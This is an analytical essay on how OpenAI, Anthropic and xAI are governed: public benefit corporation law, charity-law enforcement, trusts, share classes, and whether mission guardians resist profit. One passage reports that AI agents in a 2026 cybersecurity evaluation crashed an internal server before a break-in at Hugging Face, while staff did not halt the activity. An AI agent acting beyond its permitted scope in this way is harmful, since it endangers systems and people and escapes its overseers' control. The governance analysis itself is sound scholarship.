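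Anthropic's clause describes an activity and how the company should carry it out, while OpenAI's describes a result. A company can help "ensure" a good result by assisting a more careful rival or leaving the field, so a decision to stop building frontier models would fit OpenAI's wording better than Anthropic's. But Anthropic's clause applies more clearly to current products, because "advanced AI" plainly covers what both companies sell today. OpenAI's clause refers to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people, and OpenAI could argue that some of its products fall short of that.

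Neither purpose mentions safety. "Responsibly" comes closest, but a judge would struggle to say which launches it forbids.

The word "safely" appeared in some of the OpenAI nonprofit's tax filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reproduces the wording from each year. In the forms for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, which Sam Altman signed in November 2025, contains only the shorter mission (OpenAI, *Form 990*, 2025). Gioino writes that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but the forms she reproduces from before 2022 refer to "safe AI technology".

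Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, noticed the change and wrote in The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* that OpenAI was making profit a higher priority than safety. He warned that boards would be hard to hold accountable for something their missions do not mention. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign group's review of the company's first year in its new form, also treats the change as the removal of safety from the mission. OpenAI, quoted by Gioino, explained that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity".

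The deletion changed less in law than these critics suggest, because "safely" was removed from a tax form, not from the company's legal purpose. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation, quoted in the coalition Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposing the restructuring, already stated the purpose without that word. The restructuring also gave the new PBC a rule about safety decisions that the statute does not require.

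Ebrahim is still right that the purpose gives a court little to enforce. OpenAI's separate Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, is more specific. In it, the company promises to stop competing with and start helping a careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The attorneys general made OpenAI adopt the Charter as its guiding principles. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI has not put it there.

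The removal of the phrase about financial return has attracted less attention than the removal of "safely". But it reflects a bigger change, because OpenAI now depends on investors who expect a return.

### How xAI left, and how others could

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Its purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, and Nevada law required a yearly assessment and public report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that the company gave up this status in May 2024.

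CNBC revealed the change more than a year later. According to a Dailymotion summary of its report, xAI had never published an impact report, and Musk's lawyer still called it a public benefit corporation in a court filing in May 2025. The legal group that found the records accused xAI of using the status for publicity. During part of the same period, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

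Delaware has made it easier for a company to give up public benefit status. The original law required two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section on these special votes, and Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) has a section about nonprofits in its place. Since the 2020 amendments, a company has been able to give up the status by an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve, unless the charter requires more.

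Delaware made the change partly to encourage companies to adopt the form, which had also required a two-thirds vote. Investors may be more willing to try a structure they can abandon. The drawback is that the board and a majority of votes can end the company's commitment to the public.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could drop its public benefit status as quietly as xAI did. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could approve the amendment by themselves if the board proposed it and no special voting rule applied. The main obstacle would be the trust that can elect most of the board. OpenAI would need its Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing.

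### Does the form change what companies do?

No court appears to have held that a PBC's directors failed to properly balance the interests they must consider. Boards may have behaved well, but shareholders also have little reason to sue, because a case is expensive, hard to win and usually brings no damages.

Outsiders have sued listed PBCs under other laws. In 2021 consumers sued the egg producer Vital Farms, alleging that it had misled them about how it treated its hens. In 2022 the insurer Lemonade agreed to pay $4 million to settle claims that it had collected customers' facial data without proper consent. The plaintiffs in both cases had to rely on laws that apply to any business. The cases do not show that PBCs behave worse than other companies.

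In 2015 the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray checked benefit corporations in states that required a public report and found that fewer than one in ten had published one. Most were small, and some may not have known about the rule. Researchers cannot easily repeat this check in Delaware, where a company may show its report only to shareholders. OpenAI has agreed to publish a report every year, with the first due around the end of October 2026.

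Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the charters of the most economically important public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2021. They found most of the stated purposes too vague to have legal force or reliably constrain the company. They also argued that shareholders keep almost as much control as in an ordinary company, so a PBC will pursue the public good only as far as its shareholders want.

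A fair test would compare the conduct of listed PBCs with that of similar ordinary companies, but few PBCs are listed. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, names Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Founders who already care about the public are more likely to choose the form, so good behaviour might be due to the founders rather than the legal form.

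Lévesque (2026) compares Google's conventional corporation, OpenAI's changing structures and Anthropic's PBC in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. She concludes that all three "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favour of their financial interests. That goes too far, because Anthropic gave up defence revenue by refusing to lift its limits on military use, and OpenAI gave up an October launch.

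The PBC form seems unlikely to explain either decision, though, because the law allowed both. Anthropic was also a PBC when it withdrew its pledge to stop developing models whose risks it could not control. The difference must come from something else, such as the founders' views or the strength of the competition.

OpenAI's stricter rule had its first serious test nine months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's 2026 review reports that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the weakness and resumed the evaluations three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. The charter barred directors from considering investors' interests in such decisions, but a rule for directors has little effect if staff make the important decisions first.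 There is no public evidence that the directors knew about these decisions.

### A label, or protection when it matters?

Critics have good reason to call the PBC form just a label. A company chooses its own purpose, measures its own progress, and can later drop the form. Investors know this, which may explain why they have been willing to buy the shares. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

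Defenders of the public benefit corporation (PBC) reply that the form is most useful when someone tries to stop a board from doing the right thing. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk would be a bad steward of public debate, his offer was so high that their duties to shareholders would have pushed them to accept. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interests against the price.

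In the previous section's example, an ordinary AI developer had to accept a reckless rival's offer of $100 billion in cash over a careful rival's $95 billion offer. A public benefit corporation could probably take the lower offer if its directors had good evidence that the careful buyer would be safer. This difference is substantial because a sale can permanently decide who controls a dangerous model.

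The PBC form also helps a cautious board in ordinary shareholder suits. Directors who delay a launch do not have to invent a commercial reason for it, and their lawyers cannot tell them that profit must come first. The craigslist founders might have had a better defence if their company had been a PBC with community service in its charter, though the judge's finding that they wanted to punish eBay would still have hurt their case.

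Anthropic and OpenAI need the right to refuse the highest price less than most companies, because a hostile bidder cannot outvote Anthropic's founders and OpenAI cannot be sold without its Foundation's approval. The right would matter more to a smaller developer that was running out of money and had no controlling shareholder. Its directors could choose a safer buyer, but they could also choose a reckless one, and the public would have no right under the statute to challenge their choice.

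## Trusts, foundations and charity law as guards of a safety mission

Hardly anyone can successfully sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people not chosen by investors appoint all or most of the board. A mission guardian is such a person or body, with the power to put a company's mission above its investors' returns.

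Guardians differ in who appoints them, what they can block, who can remove them and who can sue them. The power to stop a single launch is more useful than the power only to dismiss the chief executive. A guardian that investors can remove will hesitate to cost them much money.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the crisis of 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

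The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them. Formally, this gave them about as much power as guardians of a mission can have.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him.

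About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. They included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. By 22 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him remained on the new board. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

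People still disagree about whether Altman's dismissal was about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, because directors who cannot believe what the chief executive tells them about safety will struggle to protect a safety mission, even if no particular product worries them.

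The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. A charity's assets must keep serving its purpose, and the attorneys general could have asked a court to block a restructuring that gave the charity too little in return for control.

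The restructuring that OpenAI completed that October removed the caps on investors' returns but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can veto major transactions, according to Fried and Reiter's summary of their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). Its Safety and Security Committee can block any company action related to safety and security. Fried and Reiter criticise giving guardians this much power.

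The attorneys general set several of these powers as conditions. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a board member. OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state and continue working to reduce risks to teenagers.

The committee's power is easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman was, because the committee could hold back one model for two months and OpenAI would keep its leader, its staff and most of its value.

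But the Foundation's directors are not very independent of the company they guard. According to Fried and Reiter, all but one of them also sit on the company's board. A director who voted for a launch on the company's board might later have to decide, on behalf of the Foundation, whether to stop it. The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. If a delay reduced the value of its roughly $130 billion stake by 2%, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other charitable work.

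The committee can block only what it hears about, and there is no public evidence that it knew of the warning signs staff noticed before the Hugging Face break-in.

Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### Who can enforce a charitable purpose?

Attorneys general are the main enforcers of charity law. California's nonprofit statute also lets others sue over a breach of charitable trust: the charity's directors and officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Ordinary members of the public cannot sue, and donors usually cannot sue merely because they dislike how a charity used their money.

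Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued Altman, OpenAI and others in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the charitable mission he had donated to support. California's attorney general declined to join the case. After a three-week trial, *Musk v. Altman* ended in May 2026 with a finding that Musk had sued too late. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its purpose, and will not unless an appeals court revives the claims.

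The time limit is a particular problem when a charity changes gradually. OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped investor returns in 2019, took $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023 and removed the caps in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little evidence of harm, because the caps were in place and the nonprofit still controlled everything. But by the time the harm is obvious, the time limit may have been running since one of the earlier steps. California gives its attorney general more time, up to ten years in most charity cases.

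Musk was also an awkward representative of the public, because his competing company, xAI, had quietly given up its own public benefit status. A charity's rivals have the money to sue and a reason to do so even if the charity is behaving well. The limits on who can sue protect charities from harassment, but they leave the public dependent on two elected officials.

Attorneys general can act quickly when they want to. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company, and Wrigley offered about $12 billion. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale temporarily because it might hurt the town of Hershey, and the trust gave up. The sale was unpopular with voters. An attorney general may be less eager to confront a large local employer over a danger that voters cannot see.

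California's current attorney general has shown he is willing to confront OpenAI by suing it over the Hugging Face break-in, though not mainly under charity law.

### Anthropic's trust before the share sale

Anthropic was never a charity, but its founders set up a trust to guard its mission. In 2023, Anthropic described this Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust's special class of stock, called Class T, let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

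According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the trust's appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. They lost that majority in May, when another of the trust's directors resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. The trust's appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

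The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others for more than four months. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so leaving it empty may mean only that they saw no urgent conflict. In judging the trust's record, it also matters that its appointees were not yet a majority in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to stop developing models whose risks it could not control.

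Shareholders could overrule the trust in this period. What Anthropic called a failsafe let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" because investors could use it to end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. As loops found, the company's charter contained no such power, so it was presumably in the trust agreement. Because Anthropic had not published that agreement, outsiders could not check how large the supermajority had to be.

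### Who can overrule the trust now?

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed its public offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The company now has five classes of stock. The table combines their description in Anthropic's October filing with details from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
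|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

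Public investors cannot overrule the trust by themselves, because all Class A holders together would have only 49.9% of the general vote. The old failsafe required a supermajority. If Anthropic kept it in a form that counts the founders' share, investors would need the founders' support to use it. The filing warns Class A holders that their votes will usually make no difference.

With their 50.1%, the founders decide most matters that go to shareholders, but they can't choose or remove the trust's directors on their own. They seem to need the employees for that. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That reading is consistent with the limited role of Class E, whose holders vote on "specified protections" (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

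In May 2026, before Anthropic created the Class F and Class E stock, Fried and Reiter argued that Anthropic's trustees would be careful with investors' money because investors could dismiss them. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees now have more reason to worry about the founders and staff.

The public could still decide some votes. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the proposal, 60% of the founders' votes also go in favour and it passes. The founders' own Class A shares, about 240 million each, count towards that split.

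The founders' special share disappears once their group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the filing. Staggered terms slow a takeover because an outsider cannot replace the whole board in one election.

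### What Anthropic's trustees can actually do

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes, so their main influence comes from choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but the trust would usually have to do so through the board. It can veto a decision directly only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from other companies' models.

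Before the share sale, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Such notice is valuable to an overseer outside the company.

At the time of the filing, the trust had four members and one vacancy. The members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz complains that this looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees can choose competent directors without knowing how to test a model, but they would need independent advice to use their veto well, because otherwise they would have to rely on the staff whose argument they were reviewing.

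KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust apparently appointed both. But because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules don't require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on it.

Suing the trustees would be difficult. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company could enforce the trust, as could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. Anthropic did not begin with charitable assets, so attorneys general lack the power over it that let them set conditions for OpenAI.

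### Do guardians give way to profit?

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will gradually abandon their missions for profit. The idea of amoral drift comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it in 2017 to explain why listed companies abandon social goals.

In their account, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. Suppose a shareholder with 100 shares would give up $100,000 to keep the company clean, but her decision has only a one-in-a-million chance of determining the result. Refusing the offer is then worth 10 cents to her. If the bidder offers $10 a share more than the stock is otherwise worth, accepting earns her $1,000, so she sells. Other shareholders reason in the same way. The directors can foresee this and may start polluting first, so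 that no bidder has a reason to replace them.

Hart and Zingales suggested giving less power to shareholders and more to founders or foundation-style boards, much as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this addresses the wrong problem, because the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", the employees, suppliers and partners who own a large share of the company's future profits. AI developers are unusually dependent on scarce researchers and on big technology companies' computing power, so these groups can defeat a board without voting.

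The 2023 crisis at OpenAI is strong evidence for this view. Investors had no power to remove the directors, but employees who owned stock and a partner that supplied computing power got the board's firing of Sam Altman reversed within five days. OpenAI's later removal of the caps on returns also fits it.

The theory is less convincing about employees' motives. OpenAI's staff stood to make money from the planned share sale, but many were also loyal to Altman, and the board had not told them why it removed him. They might have behaved differently if the board had published clear evidence that he had lied about a safety test. Employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* supported tools to slow development, although slowing down could make their stock less valuable.

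Anthropic's new structure will be a better test because it gives these insiders formal power. At the offering price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave each with about $4 billion. If they and the employees can overrule the trust, Anthropic has given the final decision to the people who, according to the theory, are most likely to choose profit. But these people also built the company around safety and refused to lift its limits on military use. If the trust ever tries to stop a profitable launch, their financial interests could conflict with their convictions.

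### Can guardians make things worse?

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but worry that they may also do too much. A company can reward managers for profit, which is easy to measure, but it cannot easily reward guardians for benefiting humanity. If investors cannot remove the guardians, nobody corrects their mistakes. Guardians may therefore harm investors and also set back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They find only three companies whose guardians can override investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with investors' interests: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

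To buy Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the consumer-goods company Unilever agreed to an eleven-seat board for the business. Unilever filled two seats, and the other nine went to independent directors who chose their own successors. The independent directors were responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

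The two sides kept their disputes private for about two decades. By the directors' account, they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory that the local economy depended on.

In July 2021, the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they did not want the ice cream sold in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, consumers organised boycotts and the directors sued Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever separated from its ice cream businesses in 2025.

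The main differences between the guardians are as follows:

| | Ben & Jerry's directors in 2021 | OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | OpenAI Foundation since 2025 | Anthropic's trust after the share sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | They do | They do | They do | They do |
| Main power | Protecting the mission and brand | Dismissing the chief executive | Blocking unsafe actions; appointing the board | Appointing most of the board |
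| Who can remove them | Not Unilever | Not investors | Not investors | Probably founders and employees together |
| Main outsiders who can sue | Unilever, under the merger contracts | Attorneys general | Attorneys general | Some large shareholders, under the 2023 terms |

Ben & Jerry's is the best evidence that guardians can defeat their own purpose, because its directors had a specific goal and plainly failed to achieve it. The evidence that the dispute hurt investors is weaker. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and that its chief executive resigned. But Unilever's shares fell by about 7% in one day in January 2022 because investors disliked its bid for a much larger health-care business. The bid also damaged the chief executive's standing, so it is hard to say how much harm the dispute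 did.

The paper also argues that the directors exceeded their mandate, since the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and farming, not the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. If so, the lesson may be to define a guardian's mandate more precisely. Fried's account may be right, but a second one would be useful because he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

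The case against OpenAI's guardians depends on more uncertain claims. OpenAI's investors were in serious danger of losing their money for five days, but they did not lose it, and the company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion by 2025. Fried and Reiter suggest that Altman's dismissal may have made OpenAI less safe, because Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, later left to start competitors. But several safety researchers who left in 2024 blamed the company's priorities, and some might have left even if the board had never acted. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be if Altman had led it without interruption.

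Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a good record, but it has not had a public conflict with investors. The trustees may have been careful because a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without their consent. They may also have agreed with the founders, or had little power until 2026.

### Bad design or bad execution?

A defender of guardians could reply that OpenAI's directors had a reasonable structure and used it badly. The law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal found that they acted hastily, without warning important partners or giving him a chance to respond. The directors could have secured Microsoft's neutrality, prepared a written explanation for staff and found a permanent successor willing to take over immediately.

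Better preparation might not have been enough. Directors who consulted Microsoft or senior employees would have risked Altman finding out and organising resistance before the vote. The employees would still have had a share sale to protect. Anyone who thinks the structure was sound has to explain why part-time directors with few staff of their own would usually handle such a crisis well.

The directors' only strong power was also extremely drastic. Suppose guardians believe that a chief executive's plans add one percentage point to the chance of a $500 billion harm. Dismissing him would avoid $5 billion in expected harm if it worked. But suppose there is also a 60% chance that the staff force him back and weaker guardians take over, which adds another percentage point of risk. The expected benefit, in billions of dollars, is

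0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1

so the guardians should leave him in place, even though they are right about the danger. If they could instead block one launch, they might remove only half a percentage point of risk, worth $2.5 billion, but face just a 10% chance of the same revolt. The expected benefit would then be

0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.75

or $1.75 billion. These figures are invented, but they show how the two criticisms can both be correct. Guardians whose only weapon is a drastic one will tolerate many small compromises, and may then cause a crisis when they finally act.

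OpenAI's 2025 structure is better than the one that failed because its safety committee has more limited power. It would be better still if more of its overseers did not also sit on the company's board and if staff had to report serious incidents to the committee immediately. Anthropic's trust has less power than OpenAI's committee to intervene in a particular launch, but its trustees have no financial interest in the result.

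Fried and Reiter expect future companies that install guardians to let investors remove them, as Anthropic did. This kill switch protects investors from reckless guardians, but it would also let them remove a guardian for doing its job. Whether the protection is worth that risk depends on how much harm a guardian's mistake would do. Overcautious directors at an ice cream company lose their investors money and hurt nobody else much, but if the guardian of a frontier developer is too timid, most of the harm may fall on people who have no vote.

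The paper's most troubling objection from a safety standpoint is that if a guardian stops one developer from taking a dangerous but profitable opportunity, a company without a guardian may take it instead. Regulators cannot assume that the rest of the industry will adopt guardians voluntarily. The attorneys general could insist on strong guardians at OpenAI because OpenAI, unlike Google, Meta and xAI, began as a charity.
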